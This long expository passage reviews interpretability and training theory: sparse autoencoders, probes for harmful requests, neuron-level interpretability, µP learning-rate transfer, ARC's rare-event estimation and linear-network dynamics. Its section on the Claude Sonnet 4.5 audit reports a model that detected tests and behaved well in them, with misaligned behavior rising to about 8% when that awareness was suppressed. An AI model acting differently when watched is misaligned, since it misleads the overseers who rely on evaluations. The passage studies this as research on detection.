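Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, estimated from scaling curves that inserting one of the best SAEs then available into a model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The best case he knew of was OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, which retained the equivalent of about a tenth of the original computing power. These figures are for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, and their errors can build up.

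Published scores often looked much better than this because many papers reported "loss recovered." In an example from the discussion of Bushnaq's post, a model's loss is 2, inserting an SAE raises it to 3, and deleting the activity raises it to 13. The SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%. But a rise from 2 to 3 is enormous for a language model, since developers use huge amounts of computing power to lower the loss by much less.

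An SAE can be useful even if it reconstructs activations poorly. The features it captures may be real, and a partial description of the activations may be enough for some tasks. People who defended SAEs on these grounds needed to find such tasks.

### Google DeepMind's test

In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an openly available chat model with nine billion parameters. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds the results. Researchers fit the weights to labeled examples, and a probe takes very little compute to train or run.

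The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training data, while a detector built from a few meaningful features should avoid them. The researchers therefore trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts used new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and new ways of making an alarming prompt harmless, such as asking the model only to repeat the text in capitals.

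| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activity | 1.0 on training prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones |
| One SAE feature | Couldn't fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE features | Fit the training prompts, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activity | 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones |

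Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. The last row suggests that the rest of the gap remained because the SAE discarded information about harmful intent. This loss mattered most on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor is most needed.

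SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating them from the harmful prompts. Smith and colleagues corrected this before comparing the methods, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of probes on many datasets, found such flaws about as well with simpler tools. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers as that study, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

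Smith and colleagues concluded little from one task, because the SAE may have missed a real concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no such single concept and the probe may have combined many others. They gave more weight to the overall pattern. Other groups had reported negative results for steering models and for removing knowledge from them, and the few successes seemed narrow. The team lowered the priority of SAE research. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes the result on steering. Still, if SAEs were as powerful as people had hoped, they shouldn't have had such trouble beating a weighted sum.

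Bushnaq also raises an objection that would apply even to a perfect SAE. The example is a model with directions for 1,000 animals, all built from 50 attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, and others use size, whether of an animal or a house. The model's activations can be written as a sum of animal features or as a sum of attribute features, but not as both sums added together. Whichever set an SAE finds, circuits that use the other set will be hard to interpret. One commenter replied that the attributes are the real units, since this model can't represent an elephant apart from them. Bushnaq answered that the elephant circuit still exists and would be very hard to recognize in a graph made of attributes.

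### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A linear probe needs labeled examples, so its users must already know what they want to detect. SAEs may be more useful when they don't. Anthropic had such a case before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model behaved very well in tests for misaligned behavior, but it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Good test results mean less if the model behaves well because it detects the test.

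Anthropic's researchers compared the model's SAE features early and late in the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some of the features that grew most on the test scenarios represented fake or suspicious content. The team then suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting the associated directions from its activity, and the measured rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%.

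This result gave Anthropic useful evidence that the clean test scores depended partly on the model recognizing the tests. Reading the model's answers could not have provided that evidence. The 8% figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to provoke misbehavior and subtracting a direction also disturbs anything else that relies on it.

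The audit required very little understanding of the model. The researchers needed some directions, a rough idea of what those directions represented, and a way to reduce their strength. They could do the audit without knowing how the model recognizes a test, which circuit connects that recognition to its behavior, or what most of its other features do.

The audit came three years after the work on superposition and two years after *Towards Monosemanticity*. That schedule is attractive to a funder who expects dangerous AI soon, although the part of the program that produced results was modest. Complete reverse-engineering, which many people had hoped SAEs would make possible, is still a distant goal. It is also unclear how much credit SAEs deserve for the audit. They helped researchers notice what had changed, but researchers can also find a direction to subtract without an SAE, by contrasting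 the model's activity on prompts that do and don't resemble tests.

### Training a network to be readable

OpenAI tried to avoid tangled features by training transformers with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and then removed every part that a particular task didn't need.

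In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the text. The model can still do the task when the rest of the network is removed, but not when this circuit is removed. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

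Researchers hoped for explanations this complete from SAEs but didn't get them. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so no company would build a leading product this way. Sparse models could still help with research on ordinary ones. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, values them because their true circuits are known, so researchers can check other methods against them.

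### Are neurons already readable?

Researchers developed SAEs because they had given up on interpreting individual neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. He had helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but now thinks that he and others misread it. A car feature had seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use, but Cammarata found that no later neuron uses the combination. Similarly, the neuron that seemed to represent both cats and cars was apparently detecting a V shape they share.

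He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Under superposition, one would instead expect a smaller network to pack unrelated things together.

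The figures for language models have changed a lot. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of cases had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixing of jobs to the way neurons develop. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and finally "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the audit includes.

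Heimersheim accepts that many neurons are more readable than people thought, but still thinks superposition is more likely than not. He argues that language models seem to perform more separate computations, such as looking up individual facts, than they have neurons. If so, some computations must be spread across neurons that also do other things. He is not persuaded by experiments that squeeze a layer down to 10 neurons and find no superposition, because nobody should expect it in a layer that small. Random directions among 10 neurons overlap by 0.32, which makes interference about 30 times as bad as among 10,000. Heimersheim also worries that the texts that activate a neuron most suggest a plausible but incomplete explanation of what it does.

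Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those neurons raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

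That last test is hard to pass with an explanation that is merely plausible, so it partly answers Heimersheim's worry. The other two tests are weaker, because it is fairly easy to distinguish a relevant passage from random text, and Bushnaq's warning that a small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability applies to the 2.9%. The descriptions are also most accurate when activity is strong, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

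Two other teams reached compatible conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons need be no larger than circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects, and small sets of neurons represented the step from city to state in the kind of question that Anthropic had studied with transcoders. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron they describe promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. It looks polysemantic if only its inputs are studied, but its output is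 simple. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which fits Heimersheim's view that the computation is distributed. However, the neurons involved were generally related to the fact.

There is now a fairly strong case that SAEs are not a necessary first step, but there isn't a strong case that researchers understand large models. The news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Even with a label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out what billions of interactions among neurons do together. But if Cammarata is right, they can start on that without first training an SAE, and the years spent improving SAEs achieved less than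 they appeared to.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to look meaningful by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It gives the example of BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. When this untrained network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of it correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. A standard statistical correction removes the chance correlations, but the probe's success is harder to correct for because information about the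 words survives even in a random network. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters and got reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A good average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The average can mislead even for a trained model. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE in which most features each detect one pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features do essentially all the reconstruction. Nearly every feature would get a high interpretability score, but the SAE would explain almost nothing.

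Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and counting only the difference. This check is easy to run, but it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well. Networks often contain backup pathways, so switching off the part that normally produces a behavior may not affect that behavior, and two different circuits may each look sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many conflicting explanations of the same behavior.

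A theorem could help by establishing when only one explanation is possible. SLT has something like this for its central quantity, λ, which has a single correct value for a given model and solution, even if estimates of it are poor. No comparable result guarantees that an SAE trained on a language model will recover the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. Without a theorem, researchers have to confirm each explanation by experiment, and they have little basis for assuming that a method that worked on one model will work on the next.

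How much this matters depends on what people want to conclude. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could show that a change inside the model made its behavior worse even if several explanations of the change were possible. To show that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, a developer would have to rule out every mechanism that could produce one, so finding a single convincing circuit would not be enough.

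## Infinite-width theory: setting learning rates for large models from small ones

Infinite-width theory has produced a rule that lets a developer find a good learning rate on a small network and convert it into one for a network more than a hundred times as large. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, usually have to repeat their work to find out whether a result for one model holds for the next, although they study what a network computes and the rule concerns only how to train it. Theorists reached the rule through an earlier infinite-width limit, which was easy to analyze but left out most of what makes neural networks useful.

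### The neural tangent kernel

In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, dividing the sum of the neurons' contributions by √n keeps the output from growing with n. Each weight then affects the output by about 1/√n, and one step of SGD moves each weight by about 1/√n. But there are n such weights, and their changes all push the output the same way, so the total effect is about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 10,000 neurons, the output can change completely while each weight changes by about 1%. As n goes to infinity, each weight moves less and less, but the network can still fit its training data.

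When parameters move so little, the output is nearly a linear function of them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting parameters. A training step on one example, x′, changes the output for another input, x, in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler described in 2018. It measures how much the network's output on one input changes when the network learns from another. In the infinite-width limit, K stays fixed throughout training, so theorists can calculate how training will go without running it.

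However, the hidden neurons also change by only about 1/√n, so they go on computing whatever random features they started with. This is a serious omission. A language model starts with a random list of numbers for each word, called the word's embedding, and learns to give related words related embeddings. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, point out that a very wide model in the kernel limit would hardly learn its embeddings at all. The limit leaves out the learned features and circuits that interpretability researchers look for. (Real networks can come closer to it or further from it, depending partly on how large their starting weights are.)

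### Keeping every layer learning

In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu looked for an infinite-width limit in which features do change. They proposed the maximal update parametrization (µP), a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. The rules are meant to keep each layer's activity, and the change in that activity at each training step, about the same size at any width.

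The rules follow from how sums grow. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

At the start, the weights are random and independent of the inputs, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only like √n. The starting weights should therefore shrink like 1/√n.

The updates don't cancel in this way. The gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so weights with positive and negative inputs move in opposite directions, and both moves change z the same way. Developers train most language models with Adam, a variant of SGD that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, whatever the size of its gradient. The change in z is then about η × n × the typical size of an input. To keep this change constant as n grows, η must shrink like 1/n.

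Suppose the layer has 1,000 inputs of size about 1 and the learning rate is 0.0001. One step changes z by about 0.1. At the same learning rate, doubling the width to 2,000 raises the change to 0.2. At 16 times the original width, the change would be 1.6, which is more than the starting value of z. Halving the learning rate to 0.00005 when the width doubles keeps the change at 0.1. The typical starting weight also falls from 0.032 to 0.022, which keeps z at about 1 before training.

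When the width doubles, the embedding layer's learning rate should stay the same, because the layer looks up one list of numbers per word and doesn't sum across the width. The output layer sums n terms, so its learning rate should halve. Its starting weights should also halve, because training moves the hidden activity in the direction of the output weights, and the terms then stop canceling.

| Layer | Typical starting weight when width doubles | Adam learning rate when width doubles |
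|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Same | Same |
| Hidden | Divide by √2 | Halve |
| Output | Halve | Halve |

Developers usually use one learning rate for every layer, but no single rate can meet the requirements in this table. A rate high enough for the embeddings makes the hidden and output layers unstable in a wide network. Lowering it enough to stabilize those layers nearly stops the embeddings from learning and moves the network toward the kernel limit.

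### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

If µP works, the best learning rate for a narrow network, adjusted according to the table, should also be close to the best for a wide one. The same should hold for some other hyperparameters (settings people choose before training). Yang, Hu and their collaborators at Microsoft and OpenAI tested this in 2022. They first trained small image classifiers with 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer. Over this range, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of 10 with standard settings but stayed about the same with µP.

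Their largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They searched for good hyperparameters on a model with the width reduced to 256, which had about 40 million parameters. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. Trained with the converted settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. It performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter model on their set of tests, though it did worse on some of them.

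Yang and colleagues disclosed two flaws in this comparison. The two 6.7-billion-parameter models used different forms of attention by mistake, and the new model was trained with more precise arithmetic because of numerical problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the transferred settings worked, but not of how much of the improvement came from them. Smaller experiments gave cleaner comparisons. In machine translation, copying settings from a model a quarter as wide made training fail under the standard rules, while copying them under µP matched or slightly beat direct tuning with the same amount of compute.

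The practical result came four years after the neural tangent kernel and about a year after µP. Companies adopted it quickly because it makes large models cheaper to train. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Falcon and Cohere's models among those trained with variants of µP. It also mentions signs of similar methods in commercial models: Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, Grok-2's configuration files suggest µP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites the 2022 paper.

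### Where transfer fails

The rule has also failed in some tests. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) tuned a language model with 150 million parameters and tested the settings on larger models. The learning rate transferred to models with 380 million and 600 million parameters, but at 1.43 billion the best rate was 0.003 instead of the predicted 0.01. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), µP matched a competing method on three image models but did much worse on a fourth, which had a much deeper stage than the small model used for tuning. The test was demanding because the small model had also trained on different images.

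*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that when both models use the same data, the small model usually trains on far more than is efficient for its size, so the two models are in different situations even though µP treats them alike. Many recent language models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few of many subnetworks process each word. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes reliable transfer as an open problem for models with more than about 128 of these subnetworks.

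Two groups have studied why the recipe works when it does. The argument for the 1/n rule assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in Llama-style language models and found that it lasted only briefly. After that, the effect of an update no longer grew with width as µP predicts, so a wide network needed the same relative change in its weights as a narrow one, rather than a smaller one.

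µP still worked because of weight decay, a common procedure that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After a while, the shrinking balances the growth that updates cause, and the relative size of an update settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. If developers double the width, halve η and double λ, the product ηλ stays the same, and so do the relative updates. Practitioners had already found that µP transferred best with weight decay scaled in this way. According to Kosson and colleagues, µP mainly gives wide networks a gentler start, and developers can get most of the benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning of training.

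Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, identified four differences between µP and a standard recipe and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of µP's benefit came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Raising that rate alone made the standard recipe transfer about as well as µP. Their standard recipe already lowered the hidden layers' learning rate in proportion to width and scaled weight decay to match, so the result is compatible with Kosson and colleagues' finding.

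The theory's record in these studies is mixed. It correctly identified that standard practice makes embeddings learn too slowly in wide models. But its account of the hidden layers is accurate only near the start of training, and developers got good results from the theory partly because weight decay overrode this part of it.

### Why an unreachable limit gave usable advice

µP's derivation lets the width go to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed. Real training is closer to the opposite case, with far more steps than neurons in a layer. The derivation also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas developers usually give larger models more data. It's surprising that the advice was any good.

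The method works partly because developers use the infinite-width limit only to predict how the best learning rate changes with width. They find the rate itself by experimenting on a small model, which also captures the effects of the data, the depth and anything else the theory ignores. Singular learning theory can't yet be used this way, because nobody has an experiment that takes little compute and measures the unknown constant in the free energy formula for a large model.

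Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a large one works only if the best settings converge at a smaller width than the loss does. The loss must still improve with width, or there would be no need to train the large model. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle and left it unsolved. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) stated the condition precisely. Suppose that, as the width n grows, the loss approaches its infinite-width value like n^(−α) and the best learning rate approaches its own limit like n^(−β). Near the best learning rate, the extra loss from an error in the rate is proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks like n^(−2β). Tuning on a small model then beats tuning the large one directly, for the same amount of compute, if 2β is greater than α. If α and β are both 1/2, making a network 16 times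 as wide reduces the gap between its loss and the infinite-width loss to a quarter, and reduces the extra loss from an imperfect learning rate to a sixteenth.

µP doesn't guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues constructed an artificial task on which the best learning rate stayed put up to a width of 8,192 and then shifted abruptly, so a developer who tested only smaller models would have had no warning. They suspect that transfer usually works because a few directions in parameter space account for most of the fall in the loss. Those directions behave almost identically at every width and largely determine the best learning rate, while many smaller improvements make wide models better without moving it much. Their measurements on Llama-style models support this for Adam. With Muon, a newer optimizer, progress was spread over many more directions.

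Developers who use µP on large language models rely more on experiments than on theorems, because the proofs cover much simpler cases. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) showed that in linear networks, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows under µP, but shifts substantially with width under the standard rules. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that the problem becomes harder when wider networks also train for longer, because the limit then changes.

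The theory is therefore most useful for working out how a quantity should change with size. It is little help in finding out what a network has learned, and two models with the same well-chosen learning rate could differ in whether they deceive people.

### Corrections for finite width

Theorists can also start from the infinite limit and calculate how a finite network departs from it. A neuron in a wide random network adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so its total follows a Gaussian distribution almost exactly. At large but finite width n, the departures from that distribution are small, and theorists can calculate them as a series of corrections in powers of 1/n. The departures grow with depth, because those in one layer affect the next.

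The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, uses corrections of this kind to predict a network's behavior from its weights. ARC averages over the inputs to one particular network, whereas most wide-network theory fixes an input and averages over random networks. ARC's average is more useful for safety because people want to know about the model they have.

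The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in averages because it wants to estimate the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a program labels each of a model's actions as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The average label is the probability of catastrophe. A developer could estimate it by running the model on many random inputs, but if a catastrophe happens once in a billion inputs, a million runs will probably find none. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

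### Predicting a random network's average output

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) solved a simple version of the problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output, over Gaussian inputs, of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP passes signals through a series of layers without attention.

A single neuron shows the basic idea. Suppose its total input has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs would take more computation than using the formula and be less accurate, with a typical error of about 0.006.

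For a whole network, the method works through the layers in order:

1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs.
2. Use the weights to calculate the means of the next layer's neurons and how the neurons vary together.
3. Calculate how the neurons' response to their inputs changes these quantities.
4. Repeat until the output layer, and report its mean.

The quantities are called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian. When cumulants are tracked up to order K, the mean squared error falls as 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, which is why the method is better suited to wide, shallow networks.

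They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict error target, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling as the width n grows. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, so they tested more common ones experimentally. At a width of 256, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants made them worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code is often slower than sampling on actual hardware, although nobody has seriously tried to speed it up.

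The results for rare events matter more for safety. In one test, the researchers estimated the probability that a neuron's input exceeded a high threshold. For probabilities near two in a million, their method's typical error was under 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

### What ARC hopes to do with trained networks

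All of these guarantees are for untrained networks. Training selects weights for their combined effect, which can make a few high-order patterns among neurons important, and the method ignores those patterns. In a first attempt to use the estimates for training, Wu and colleagues taught a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than SGD, perhaps because the estimates get worse once the weights are no longer random.

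*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares ARC's project to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the much harder inductive step is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. ARC's idea is to record structure as it appears during training and pass this record to the estimator as advice. The advice could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read. Mechanistic interpretability usually aims at explanations that people can understand, but ARC needs only one that an algorithm can use to calculate probabilities. If that worked, a developer could estimate the risk of deception without first finding every circuit that might produce it, and could then train the model to reduce the estimate.

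Progress on this step is limited. By November 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained, so the features stay fixed, as in the neural tangent kernel. ARC also has a collection of tiny trained networks, *AlgZoo*, and would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) announces a public contest for better estimates on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

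Even an estimator for trained networks would not be enough. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), ARC would also need a mathematical definition of good behavior to train toward and a way to handle real inputs, such as chatbot messages, whose distribution can't be written as a simple formula the way a Gaussian can.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that every regularity in a network's behavior has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

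## Theories of training dynamics: networks whose learning can be solved exactly

Theorists can also simplify a network by removing the nonlinear step inside each neuron, rather than by making the network infinitely wide. The result is a linear network, the kind that researchers used to check LLC estimates. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but its training is surprisingly complex. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a formula for what such a network has learned at every moment of training, and the formula shows that it learns in stages.

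### One equation for each pattern

Suppose a network with two layers of weights learns to predict the traits of living things from their names. The difference between plants and animals affects many traits, so it is a strong pattern in the data, while the difference between robins and canaries is a weak one. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of matrix algebra, splits the data into such patterns and gives each a strength, s.

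For each pattern, the network has one effective weight per layer, w₁ and w₂. It expresses the pattern with strength a = w₁w₂, and its loss on the pattern is ½(s − a)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, because changing one layer has little effect while the other is near zero. The product rule then gives

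τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)

If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and both squares equal a:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is near zero, speeds up, and slows again as a approaches its target. From a starting strength a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)]

It reaches half its target at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern three times as strong as another learns well ahead of it:

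| Target, s | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97τ | 1.33τ | 1.70τ |
| 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |

When the strong pattern reaches 90%, the weak one is at 3%. The total loss falls from 5 to about 0.5, barely changes until 2.35τ, and then falls again. During the pause the network is near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but moving in some directions would still reduce it. These stages require two layers. With one layer, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and both patterns would reach half strength at 0.69τ.

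The solution is exact only under strong assumptions. The inputs must be uncorrelated and equally variable, the starting weights must line up with the patterns so that the patterns don't interfere, and the two layers must start equally strong. Training must also use all the data at every step, and the steps must be tiny. Saxe and colleagues found that simulations from small random weights still followed the curves closely. A network with nonlinear neurons did too, on the same task, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem. Using random batches, as SGD does, also seems to matter little. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that the noise in SGD mainly delays when the network learns the patterns and doesn't change the order in which it learns them.

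### Large and small starting weights

The factor w₁² + w₂² is the neural tangent kernel for this pattern, and the size of the starting weights determines whether it stays fixed.

If w₁ starts at 10 and w₂ at 0, the output starts at zero. Under these equations w₁² − w₂² never changes, so a network that learns a pattern with s = 1 ends with w₁ at 10.0005 and w₂ at about 0.1. The first layer hardly changes, so the network keeps its original features and learns only how to use them. The kernel stays at about 100, so patterns with targets of 1 and 3 both reach half strength at about 0.007τ instead of being learned in stages.

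If both weights start at 0.032, as in the table, each has to grow about 32-fold to reach s = 1, and the kernel grows 1,000-fold. Both layers learn, and the network learns the patterns one at a time. Smaller starting weights separate the stages further. With a₀ at one millionth, the two patterns' halfway points are 4.4τ apart instead of 2.1τ. Theorists call fixed-feature learning "lazy" and feature learning "rich," and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for linear networks across this range.

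Whether a network learns in stages therefore depends on how people start it, as well as on the data.

### The edge of stability

The exact solution assumes tiny steps, but developers prefer large ones because they make training faster. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½Sx², where S is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηS)x. If η is 0.01 and the curvature is 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum but shrinks. If the curvature is 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times as large. x grows whenever S is above 2/η, which is 200 here.

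In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others showed that successful full-batch training usually doesn't stay below this boundary. The largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run.

Training doesn't diverge because the swings reduce the sharpness S. When the parameters swing a distance x to either side of a central point, the average gradient includes an extra term, ½x²∇S, so gradient descent also moves toward lower sharpness. If the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the swings grow until this term brings the sharpness back below 2/η. The swings then shrink, the sharpness starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has a theory of why sharpness tends to rise.

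### Central flows

The individual swings are chaotic and hard to calculate. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, described the average path instead. When one direction is at the edge, their equation is

dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ² ∇S(θ)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η:

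σ² = −2 (∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

So the theory can calculate the size of the swings without following them. In effect, the average path is ordinary downhill motion with the part that would raise the sharpness removed. The swings also add σ²/η to the average loss, so the theory can predict the smoothed loss curve a developer would see.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on six types of network, including image classifiers and a small transformer, trained on either part of a standard image dataset or an artificial sorting task. The predicted loss curves generally matched the measured ones closely. The predicted parameters also stayed near the real ones, whereas the usual small-step approximation drifted away once training reached the edge. A similar equation worked for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum (carrying part of each step over into the next).

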